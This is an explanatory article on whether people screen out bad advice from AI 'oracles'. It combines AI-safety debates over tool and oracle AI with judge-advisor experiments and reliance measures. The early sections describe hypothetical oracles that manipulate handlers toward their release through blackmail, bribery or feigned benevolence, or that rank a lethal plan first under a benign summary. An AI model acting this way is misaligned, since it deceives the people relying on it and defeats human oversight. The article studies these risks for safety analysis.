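# How well people screen machine advice: evidence from judge-advisor experiments

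## What is the claim that people filter out bad machine answers?

In the literature on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), an oracle is "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, *Thinking inside the box*). It might recommend a drug or forecast a share price, but people decide what to do about the answer. Armstrong and his colleagues had in mind machines far more intelligent than their users. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous.

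Part of an oracle's appeal is that a harmful recommendation has no effect until a person carries it out, and that person can refuse. The filtering claim holds that people will reject an oracle's bad answers before anyone acts on them. This is a claim about how people behave, so experiments can test at least some of it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run judge-advisor experiments, in which a person answers a question, sees an advisor's answer and then answers again. In many recent versions, the advisor is a machine.

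### What happens if nobody filters

In a published exchange about oracles (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), the programmer Jaan Tallinn worried that anyone could turn an oracle into something that acts by attaching a trivial "master" program, which repeatedly queries the oracle for the best next step and carries it out. In his example, the program keeps querying the oracle for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answered that hooking up a route planner to drive one's car is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

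A user who does whatever the oracle recommends is in effect a program that carries out its recommendations, only slower. The oracle then has almost as much control over events as if it acted itself, so restricting it to answers does little more than delay its effects.

Answers can also change the facts they describe. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies in a simulated market where investors and customers respond to the forecast. Each company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with no forecast therefore earns 7.8 if the forecast is 6. For the same company, a forecast of 10.5 comes exactly true, so someone who later checks it against the accounts will find no error.

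### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the Institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a route "for me to consider, use and export or discard as I wish".

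He distinguished his tool from what the Institute called "Oracle AI", which he understood to be a machine with its own goals that its makers either locked in a box or carefully designed so that its goal was to help. He described a tool as having no goals at all. The definition of an oracle at the top of this section is based on what a system can do, so it covers both.

Karnofsky's objection relies on the user less than one might expect, because his main reason for thinking a tool safe is that nothing in its instructions rewards deception. He does allow that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. The only safeguard then is that the user can discard the answer, and he offers no evidence that users will notice the mistake. He comes nearest in the exchange with Tallinn, where he describes a user who adds constraints or enters a new destination "if you realize that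 it's taking you to the wrong place", but that correction depends on the user noticing the error.

He also told Tallinn that such a machine would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks. He expected some human review to be temporary. When a tool proposes to collect more data, programmers could let it skip particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable.

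In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once guessed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about the risks, and that the tool-agent distinction was a good candidate for such a reason. He changed his mind after getting to know the field better. His change of view concerns what experts had thought through, and it doesn't settle whether users catch errors.

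### What the critics said about the person's review

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a machine much more powerful than its users, and without their values, is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) discussed how a machine would explain its answers. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. Yudkowsky also argued that if an oracle recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted, so they would have to take the answer on faith.

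Designers might then require understandable plans. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this goes wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is near and unavoidable, the patient believes it and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The patient can understand the reply but has no way to check it, and is harmed by believing it.

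Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to work out what is gained, and how much, when a human "approves a suggestion", and that he had not got far. He did not conclude that human approval is worthless, but neither man had an estimate of how much protection a user's approval provides.

He also doubted that the user would stay in the loop. Most software runs without human input. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's advice, because getting that advice would take more effort than it is worth. The essayist Gwern, whom *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) quotes, argued similarly that AIs limited to supporting humans would be less economically valuable than more autonomous ones. The filtering claim assumes that a person is there to filter, but if he and Gwern are right, ordinary cost-cutting may remove that person, however well the filtering works.

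In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) challenged the review itself. He argued that a real plan from a very intelligent machine would consist of specific actions, such as funding one laboratory, emailing a certain politician and typing a certain sequence of commands, rather than a stated goal like "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". Nobody can judge such a plan by reading it, so the user has to judge a summary written by the machine. If designers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was good, a plan to kill everyone could be ranked first with the summary "cure all humans". Armstrong thought that having designers spot-check summaries would be better than nothing but "hardly weighty as a security measure".

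Armstrong then granted that people can filter out some bad plans. If a plan consisted of killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on, people would become suspicious after a death or two and stop it, even if it were disguised. But he concluded that a search for plans that will succeed excludes any plan people would halt and keeps those they won't want to halt until it is too late. As users reject visible faults more reliably, a larger share of the faults that remain are ones they cannot see.

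Readers of the essay disputed this, and the disagreement depends on what the machine scores. If it scores each plan by how well the plan would work once carried out, the search does not favour seductive plans, because the user's reaction to the answer is not part of the calculation. That reaction is included if the machine instead scores what will happen after the answer appears on the screen. One reader also objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, while Karnofsky had imagined one whose reasoning people could inspect.

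Armstrong and his Oxford colleagues worried that an oracle might manipulate the people using it. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite *Thinking inside the box* for ways a knowledgeable oracle might get its handlers to give it more control: feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers whose effects lead indirectly to its release. They admit they do not know how easy it is to manipulate people through answers, or what precautions users would take. They mention informal role-plays in which a person playing the oracle often talked a human supervisor into letting it out, but these are weak evidence about machines.

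They respond by assuming the worst, that at least one available answer will lead to the machine's release, and they design around it. One of their oracles earns a reward only on the rare occasions when an automatic system scores the answer and no human reads it, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader. The other can choose only from a short list of answers that its makers have reason to think safe. Neither design relies on readers to recognise a dangerous answer.

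### The four premises

Freedom to say no is not enough to make an oracle safe. The filtering claim needs all of the following:

1. The user has some basis for judging the answer that does not come from the oracle.
2. The user follows bad answers less often than good ones.
3. The difference is large enough to stop most of the harm.
4. All this still holds when the errors are ones the user cannot easily see.

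Google Maps is close to an ideal case. Drivers know where they want to go, often know some of the roads, and can usually spot a bad route in time to turn round. A wrong turning delays them by a few minutes. The protein is a much worse case, because the user has almost no knowledge to check the answer against and may learn of the error only when patients fall ill.

People can satisfy the second premise and still fail to prevent most of the harm. For example, if an oracle gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad, and its users follow 90 per cent of the good answers and 60 per cent of the bad ones, they can tell good from bad to some degree, but they still follow 30 bad answers. If one of the 50 would do more damage than all the others together, whether users reject that one matters more than how many they reject.

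### One judge-advisor trial, from start to finish

*Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the procedure that most of the relevant experiments use, though not to study oracles. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) recounts Sniezek and Buckley's complaint that research on group decisions studied equal partners, while research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither covered someone who consults a doctor or a financial adviser. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) quotes their call for studies that "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations".

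In a judge-advisor experiment, the judge makes the final decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor, a person or a machine, only gives an opinion. In the early experiments with human advisors, the two did not talk. The advisors wrote down their recommendations, and the experimenters passed them to the judges. This separated the effect of the advice from the effects of the advisor's charm, rank and arguments.

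The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the same steps with AI advisors. Participants read a profile of a person, make a two-way prediction about that person, and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and have to identify the features the AI highlighted, which shows that they have read the advice. Finally, they make a final prediction and rate their confidence again. The experimenters can compare the two predictions to see what the advice changed.

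Trials in which the AI disagrees with the participant's first prediction are the informative ones, because the participant must either switch to the AI's answer or keep their own. Other experiments ask for a number, such as a product's sales, so the participant can also move part of the way toward the advice. Researchers measure this movement as the weight of advice, which is the distance the participant moves divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice.

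The claim that people filter out bad machine answers requires screening, which means following correct advice more often than incorrect advice. Judges can go wrong in two opposite directions. Discounting means giving advice less weight than its accuracy deserves; psychologists call it egocentric when judges do so in favour of their own first opinion. Wholesale deference means adopting the advisor's answer with little or no checking, so bad answers are not filtered out. A stubborn judge also rejects good advice, so rejecting bad advice is not enough to show screening.

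A trial of this kind tests screening directly if the experimenter knows the right answers and mixes some wrong advice in with the good. The judges' first answers also show how accurate they are alone, and so whether they have an independent basis for their views. But the procedure may overstate how often people have such a basis, because it requires judges to form an opinion before they see any advice. Yaniv et al. (2012) contrast people who hold a preliminary view with people who know almost nothing about a task and can only combine what others tell them. Many people who consult an oracle will be in the second group, and the rest won't be required to form a view before they ask.

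The advice in these experiments usually contains less information than Karnofsky had in mind. His tool would show the recommended action along with its expected consequences and the alternatives. In many experiments the judge sees only a number or a choice, and so has less to check but also less that could be misleading.

Laboratory experiments can only partly show whether screening stops most of the harm. They measure how often people follow wrong advice, but estimates of how much damage each wrong answer would do have to come from other sources.

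Errors that users cannot easily see are even harder to study, but an experimenter with an answer key can plant mistakes that the judge lacks the knowledge to spot. The standard trial leaves out the case that troubled Armstrong, an advisor whose answers depend on how the judge is likely to react. Treffenstädt points out that in many of these studies the advisor is just a series of computer-generated numbers or a set of answers from an earlier experiment.

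## How is advice-taking measured, and what would good screening look like?

The usual measure of advice-taking is the weight of advice. Suppose a judge guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, sees an advisor's estimate of 160, and settles on 120. The judge has moved 20 of the 60 coins that separated the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 20/60, or 0.33. The general formula is:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

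A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 that they moved halfway toward it, and 1 that they adopted it fully. The formula goes back to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer and is now standard. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets in which researchers used it or a close variant.

### Where the formula goes wrong

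If the advice equals the first answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, asked students to estimate annual rainfall from noisy measurements and then showed them a simulated colleague's estimate. In the first study, the researchers had to drop four trials, 0.07 per cent of the total, because the colleague's estimate was identical to the student's first one.

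That is a small loss of data, but agreement affects people too. Across six experiments, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found that judges were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was close to it. Keeping the first estimate gives a weight of zero, yet close advice raised the judges' confidence the most. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* argues more broadly that researchers should look beyond a person's best guess to the probabilities the person assigns to all the possible answers. This matters for the filtering claim because, if an oracle repeats a mistake its user has already made, the weight of advice is undefined, although the user may now be surer of the mistake.

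The weight can also be misleading when the advice is close to the first answer. With a first answer of 100, advice of 102 and a final answer of 105, the weight is 2.5, mostly because the denominator is only 2. Judges sometimes also move away from the advice, which gives a negative weight. Researchers commonly truncate these values, setting those above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0. In their second study, Schultze and Chen reset 2.89 per cent of the weights to 1 and 1.75 per cent to 0.

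Truncating negative weights to 0 can make advice look influential when it had no influence. Suppose a judge ignores worthless advice but rethinks each estimate, so that half the final answers drift toward the advice by a weight of 0.2 and half drift away by the same amount. The true average weight is 0, but truncation turns every −0.2 into 0 and raises the average to 0.1. Schultze and Chen avoided this in their first study by truncating at −1 instead, because they wanted to measure how much weight judges gave to an advisor they knew was only guessing. They found a weight of 0.08.

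Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose estimating the weight by regression over many trials instead of by division on each trial. In Rebholz's (2023) version, the final answer equals ω × advice + (1 − ω) × first answer + random error, and the weight ω can vary between people, questions and types of advisor. A trial on which the advice matches the first answer then causes no problem.

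### One average, several kinds of judge

An average weight of 0.4 could come from 100 people who each move 40 per cent of the way towards the advice, or from 60 people who ignore it and 40 who adopt it fully.

In practice, weights tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. When Schultze and Chen compared German and Chinese students on the rainfall task, the average weights differed modestly, at 0.37 and 0.44 respectively. But the most common response among the German students was to ignore the advice, while among the Chinese students it was to average it with their own estimate.

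Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, deal with this by modelling advice-taking as two steps. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice (weight 0), adopt it (weight 1) or compromise. Only a judge who compromises goes on to choose a weight between 0 and 1. This "dual-hurdle" model estimates the probability of each choice separately from the size of the compromise, so:

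average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among those who compromise

If 20 per cent of judges adopt the advice, 30 per cent decline it and 50 per cent compromise at an average weight of 0.4, the overall average weight is again 0.4 (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4).

Separating the steps can change the explanation of a result. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed data from the 2015 experiments on distance and found that judges gave little weight to nearby advice because they often declined it. Egocentric discounting, in contrast, arose mainly among judges who compromised but stayed too close to their own estimates.

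In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied a dual-hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Overall, judges compromised most often and adopted advice outright relatively rarely. The studies differed a great deal, though, and in some, judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

For the filtering claim, the share of people who adopt the advice outright matters more than the average shift toward it. A doctor who moves 40 per cent of the way toward a dangerously high dose gives a smaller overdose than one who adopts the recommendation. Many decisions, such as whether to operate, also leave no room for compromise. Helmer and colleagues found a low rate of adoption, which is mildly reassuring, but that rate covers both good and bad advice, so it may mean only that people rejected a lot of good advice.

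### How much weight should advice get?

A low weight can look like healthy caution. Whether it is depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor are.

Suppose both give unbiased estimates, meaning that neither tends to err high or low, and that their errors are independent. Let V_J be the judge's error variance (the average squared error) and V_A the advisor's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the final answer is (1 − w) × first answer + w × advice, and its error variance is:

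V = (1 − w)² V_J + w² V_A

To find the weight that makes V smallest, set its derivative with respect to w to zero:

−2(1 − w) V_J + 2w V_A = 0

w = V_J / (V_J + V_A)

The best weight is therefore the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reach the same result by a different method and give the example of a judge with an error variance of 3 and an advisor with an error variance of 1. The advice then deserves a weight of 3/4. Other weights give these results:

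| Weight of advice | Error variance of the final answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 (average) | 1.00 |
| 0.75 (best) | 0.75 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 1.00 |

A judge who gives advice a weight of 0.3 does far better than one who ignores it, but still has about twice the error variance that the best weight would give. Bailey and colleagues describe 0.5 as the rational weight, which is correct only if the judge and the advisor are equally accurate. In the rainfall task, an advisor with twice as many measurements as the judge has half the error variance, so the best weight is 0.67. If an oracle's error variance were 1/99 of its user's, the best weight would be 0.99.

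Judges rarely know these variances. Bednarik and Schultze also worked out what happens when a judge gets the ratio wrong. If the judge in their example overrates his or her relative ability threefold, the judge and advisor seem equally accurate, so the judge averages their estimates and the error variance rises from 0.75 to 1.

The formula also assumes that the advice is unbiased. If the advice is too high by b on average, the judge should add b² to V_A. With a bias of 3, the best weight in the example falls from 0.75 to 3/(3 + 1 + 9), or 0.23. A judge who follows the formula without knowing about the bias will still use 0.75, which is more than three times the best weight.

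### Why the weight of advice cannot show screening

The best weight is set for an advisor's answers as a batch, but screening requires the judge to assess each answer separately. In the coin example, a judge who gives every piece of advice a weight of 0.33 moves from 100 to 120. If the jar holds 160 coins, this cuts the error from 60 to 40. If it holds 100, the same move creates an error of 20 where there was none, even though the weight of advice is the same.

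Averaging the weight over many trials doesn't show whether a judge is screening. Suppose 80 per cent of the advice is correct. A judge who always gives advice a weight of 0.33 has the same average as one who gives 0.40 to correct advice and 0.05 to incorrect advice, but only the second is screening. Researchers can distinguish the two by calculating separate weights for correct and incorrect advice, though they must then decide how far off an estimate must be to count as wrong.

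Giving more weight to better advisors isn't screening in this sense either, because people can know an advisor's overall record without knowing which of its answers are wrong. The students in the rainfall task gave more weight to advisors who had more measurements, but the experimenters had told them how many measurements each estimate was based on.

### Four ways a disagreement can end

Questions with two possible answers make screening easier to study, because each piece of advice is simply right or wrong. When the person's first answer and the advice differ, exactly one of them is correct. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues that gives four outcomes:

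| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Under-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table. The first is how often people keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong. The second is how often they switch from a wrong first answer when the advice is right. A perfect screener scores 1 on both. Someone who always keeps their first answer scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always takes the advice scores the reverse.

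The scheme leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. As von Felten and colleagues point out, nobody can tell then whether the person relied on the AI or just kept the same opinion. Not all researchers leave these cases out. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and about ten of them counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake. Ten others used the narrower scheme, and the remaining two used a third classification.

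The choice can make a large difference. Suppose an AI gives wrong answers to 100 questions with two possible answers, and its users would have got 60 of them right by themselves. They switch to the AI's answer in 12 of those 60 cases, so the narrow scheme gives an over-reliance rate of 20 per cent. But the users also made the AI's mistake on the other 40 questions. If they stick to those answers, they act on 52 of the 100 wrong answers. The narrow rate is the right measure of how much the AI changed people's minds. The filtering claim is about how many wrong answers people act on, so it needs the wider count, especially where users know little and would often have been wrong anyway.

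Raees and Papangelis also warn against two simpler measures: how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time scores very well on agreement without screening any of the advice.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

Researchers can measure two rates even when people see the recommendation before giving their own answer, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) assumes they do. The rates are H, the share of correct advice that people follow, and F, the share of incorrect advice that they follow. A person who screens advice has a higher H than F.

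The difference between the two rates is hard to interpret, because both tend to be higher for people who accept more advice in general. Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, offers a way to measure the ability to tell good advice from bad separately from the general readiness to accept advice. It assumes that each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how sound it is, and that the person accepts the advice if this impression is above some threshold. Impressions vary, but correct advice makes a better one on average.

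Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that correct and incorrect advice make, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The usual formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If people follow correct and incorrect advice equally often, d′ is 0. The value of c is negative for people who accept advice readily and positive for people who are hard to persuade. Someone who follows a third of the correct advice and a third of the incorrect advice has a d′ of 0 and a c of about 0.43.

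The formulas fail for a person who follows every piece of advice, because z(1) is infinite, so researchers usually adjust rates of 0 and 1 slightly inward. The assumption of equal normal curves may also be wrong. Finally, d′ depends on the errors in the advice as well as on the people judging it, so almost anyone will get a high d′ if the experimenter plants obvious mistakes.

### Two people with the same discrimination

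Suppose Person A follows 70 per cent of correct advice and 40 per cent of incorrect advice. The two z-values are 0.52 and −0.25, so d′ is about 0.78 and c is about −0.14. Person B follows 90 per cent of correct advice and 70 per cent of incorrect advice, with z-values of 1.28 and 0.52, so d′ is about 0.76 and c is about −0.90. They are almost equally good at telling correct from incorrect advice, but B is much more willing to follow advice.

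Suppose each of them receives 1,000 answers to questions with two options, and 100 of the answers are wrong. The table also includes someone who follows every answer. We assume that anyone who rejects an answer chooses the other option.

| | Person A | Person B | Follows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers acted on | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Correct answers rejected | 270 | 90 | 0 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 690 | 840 | 900 |

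Judged by accuracy, A is the worst of the three and the person who doesn't screen at all is the best. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy can improve just because people accept more of a good AI's recommendations, without getting any better at catching its errors.

The order reverses if we count only the bad answers that get through. A stops 30 more of them than B does, but it also rejects 180 more good answers. A is therefore the better filter only if acting on a bad answer does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a good one. For a restaurant recommendation it probably doesn't, but for a drug that could kill the patient it may do far more.

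The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a given level of discrimination. If a share q of the answers is wrong, and acting on a wrong answer is k times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, then under the normal-curve assumptions the best c is ln[kq / (1 − q)] / d′. With 10 per cent of answers wrong, both errors equally harmful and a d′ of 0.77, the best c is about −2.85, and a person using that threshold follows more than 99 per cent of the wrong answers. So people with weak discrimination may accept nearly everything from a good advisor without being lazy or gullible, because they lose more by second-guessing it than they gain. With the same share of wrong answers, the best c is 0 if acting on a wrong answer is nine times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

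People who discriminate poorly can avoid more bad advice by raising their threshold, but they will also reject a lot of good advice. To follow 95 per cent of correct answers and only 5 per cent of incorrect ones, a person needs a d′ of about 3.3, more than four times that of A or B. Of the same 1,000 answers, that person would follow 5 incorrect ones and reject 45 correct ones. But d′ doesn't account for how harmful each wrong answer is.

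### How much each kind of mistake costs

Person B makes fewer right decisions than the AI would alone, which suggests that B relies on it too little. Yet B also accepts 70 per cent of the AI's errors, which is over-reliance on the usual definition. Studies of people working with AI have repeatedly found this combination. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to resolve the apparent contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

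Guo and colleagues define reliance as an overall rate, the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then ask how much the person loses by having the wrong rate, and how much by following the AI in the wrong cases. Their method compares four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own first answer, whichever is better.
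- The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between the answers as well as the information allows.
- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- B is the real person's score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for both losses:

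reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

For example, suppose the baseline is 70 per cent correct, the benchmark is 90, the constrained benchmark is 86 and the person scores 74. The possible gain is 20 points. The person loses 4 of these by relying on the AI too much or too little overall, a reliance loss of 0.2, and another 12 by following it on the wrong questions, a discrimination loss of 0.6. Persuading this person to trust the AI a bit more or a bit less would fix the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

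Unlike d′, these scores can reflect the stakes, because researchers can assign a larger penalty to a more dangerous mistake. They also don't overweight harmless mistakes. For example, if the person and the AI are equally accurate on a question and neither has useful information, following the AI too often does no harm.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that over-reliance had kept them from doing better still. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

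The size of that loss depends on the benchmark, which is hard to estimate. Every question in the test is different, so an ideal decision-maker that learns from the experimental data can in effect memorise the right answers, which makes the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with similar cases grouped together, which makes the benchmark too low, and reached the same conclusions.

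They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was consistently better than the participants, and even an ideal decision-maker with access to both opinions would have scored only slightly higher than the AI alone. A participant who rejected more of the AI's answers would mostly have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. People can filter out a machine's errors only if they know something that helps tell those errors from its correct answers, and in this experiment the participants' own judgments added almost no information of that kind.

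## How do people weigh advice from other people?

Psychologists studied how people use advice from other people before they studied advice from machines, so the results with human advisors serve as a baseline. In most of these experiments, people adjust their answers toward the advice, but less than its accuracy justifies.

### The early experiments

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others. They then stopped giving feedback and offered advice instead. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, reports that these judges shifted their judgments about 20 to 30 per cent of the way toward the advice. They took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, but even experienced judges took some from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help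 completely. Harvey and Fischer also found that experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, and inferred that they wanted to share responsibility for a possible mistake.

Harvey and Fischer concluded that people take advice for three reasons: to accept help, to improve their judgments and to share responsibility. Of these, only the wish to improve their judgments gives people a reason to reject bad advice.

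Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used a simpler task in which students guessed the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls, then saw someone else's guess and answered again. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. Students gave good advisors more weight than poor ones but discounted both. Advisors lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

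Yaniv's first study in 2004 used the same kind of question, but 30 students answered 15 questions without seeing the right answers. Each piece of advice was a guess by a randomly chosen student from an earlier study. The advisors' guesses were off by 50 years on average and the judges' first answers by 56, so the advice deserved about as much weight as the judge's own opinion. The judges gave it an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. If judge and advisor make independent errors, a weight of 0.27 is right only when the advisor's error variance is 2.7 times the judge's.

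### How much accuracy do people lose?

Yaniv's students lost little by giving advice too little weight. The advice cut their average error by 20 per cent, from 56.2 years to 44.8. Using the right answers, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 higher than the students' own average. If they had raised their weight by 0.17 on every question, their errors would have shrunk by only another 3 to 6 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

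A judge can get most of the benefit of a second opinion even by giving it much less than the best weight. If judge and advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is 0.5, which cuts the judge's typical error (the square root of the error variance) by 29 per cent. A weight of 0.27 cuts it by 22 per cent.

People lose more accuracy by underweighting advice when the advice is more valuable. Yaniv et al. call the loss of accuracy "considerable", and report that it grows with the number of advisors, because people give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two or eight. If a judge gives a weight of 0.27 to the average of eight independent advisors, each as accurate as the judge, the judge's typical error falls by 26 per cent. Counting all nine opinions equally would cut it by 67 per cent.

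A single very accurate advisor has the same effect. If an oracle's error variance were 1/99 of its user's, a weight of 0.27 would cut the user's typical error by 27 per cent, while the best weight would cut it by 90 per cent. Discounting that reduces students' accuracy very little would lose most of the improvement such an oracle could offer.

### Choosing one answer instead of averaging

Soll and Larrick (2009) ran four experiments that examined what judges do on individual questions. As Bednarik and Schultze summarise them, judges chose one of the two estimates in close to half of cases, usually their own. They took a straight average in about 20 per cent of cases and used some other mixture in the rest. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, compare these experiments with three other studies and find that people rejected the advice completely 25 to 60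 per cent of the time and adopted it completely only 2 to 13 per cent of the time.

Choosing between one's own estimate and an advisor's, instead of averaging them, often wastes information. Suppose a jar holds 130 coins. If the judge guesses 100 and the advisor says 160, each is wrong by 30, but their average is exactly right. Averaging helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If both are too high or both too low, the error of the average is midway between the two errors, which is no worse on average than picking one estimate at random.

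In Soll and Larrick's model, whether a judge does better by averaging the two opinions or choosing one depends on three quantities: the difference in ability between judge and advisor, the judge's chance of spotting who is better, and the overlap between their errors. Averaging is more accurate in most cases. Choosing is more accurate when one person is much better and the judge can tell who it is, and its advantage grows if the two share a bias. An oracle far more accurate than its user could meet these conditions, but a user who chose would then adopt nearly every answer and filter out almost none.

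### Responding to labels is different from catching errors

The best estimate of the average weight people give to advice is 0.39, from a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues of 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the results suggested that some studies with low weights had not been published. The participants' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, although very few were under 18 or over 65.

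The description of the advisor did make a difference:

| How the experimenters described the advisor | Average movement toward the advice |
|---|---|
| Suggesting low quality | 32 per cent |
| Neutral | 37 per cent |
| Suggesting high quality | 48 per cent |

The increase in weight from neutral to high quality is clear. The evidence for an increase from low to neutral is weaker. One of the statistical models showed an increase, but Bailey and colleagues conclude that the two weights did not differ. They suggest that people worry more about bad advice from an average advisor than they hope for good advice. The psychologist Jaquiery points out in the chapter *Context of advice* that even 48 per cent is too little if the advisor is more accurate than the judge.

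People therefore respond to information about an advisor's quality, but, as in the rainfall task, that is not the same as screening. Suppose a respected historian misdates one treaty by 50 years. A reader who first had the right date and gives the historian's answer a weight of 0.48 ends up 24 years off, and can't tell from the label that this answer is wrong. A track record has the same limitation, and people can build one up only after they learn the right answers. Some influences on advice-taking have even less to do with accuracy. *Trust Is a Two-Way Street*, for example, proposes that people are more willing to follow advice when the advisor trusts them.

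Bailey and colleagues could not determine whether people also respond to the accuracy of the advice itself. When they examined accuracy alone, it predicted how much weight people gave the advice. But they could code accuracy for only 35 per cent of the results, so they left it out of the analysis that separated the effects of the different influences.

Yaniv's third study comes closer to testing screening. He created advice for 76 students by shifting their own first answers 15 to 75 years earlier or later. Half of the advice was shifted toward the correct date and half away from it. On average across groups and distances, the students gave the helpful advice a weight of about 0.34 and the unhelpful advice about 0.28. They therefore showed some ability to tell which direction was right, perhaps because they remembered more facts that supported the helpful advice. But they still moved more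 than a quarter of the way toward the unhelpful advice, and their average error barely changed.

People also rely on advice more when they are less able to check it. Bailey and colleagues found that when advisors were described neutrally, people moved 35 per cent of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts.

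### The distance effect

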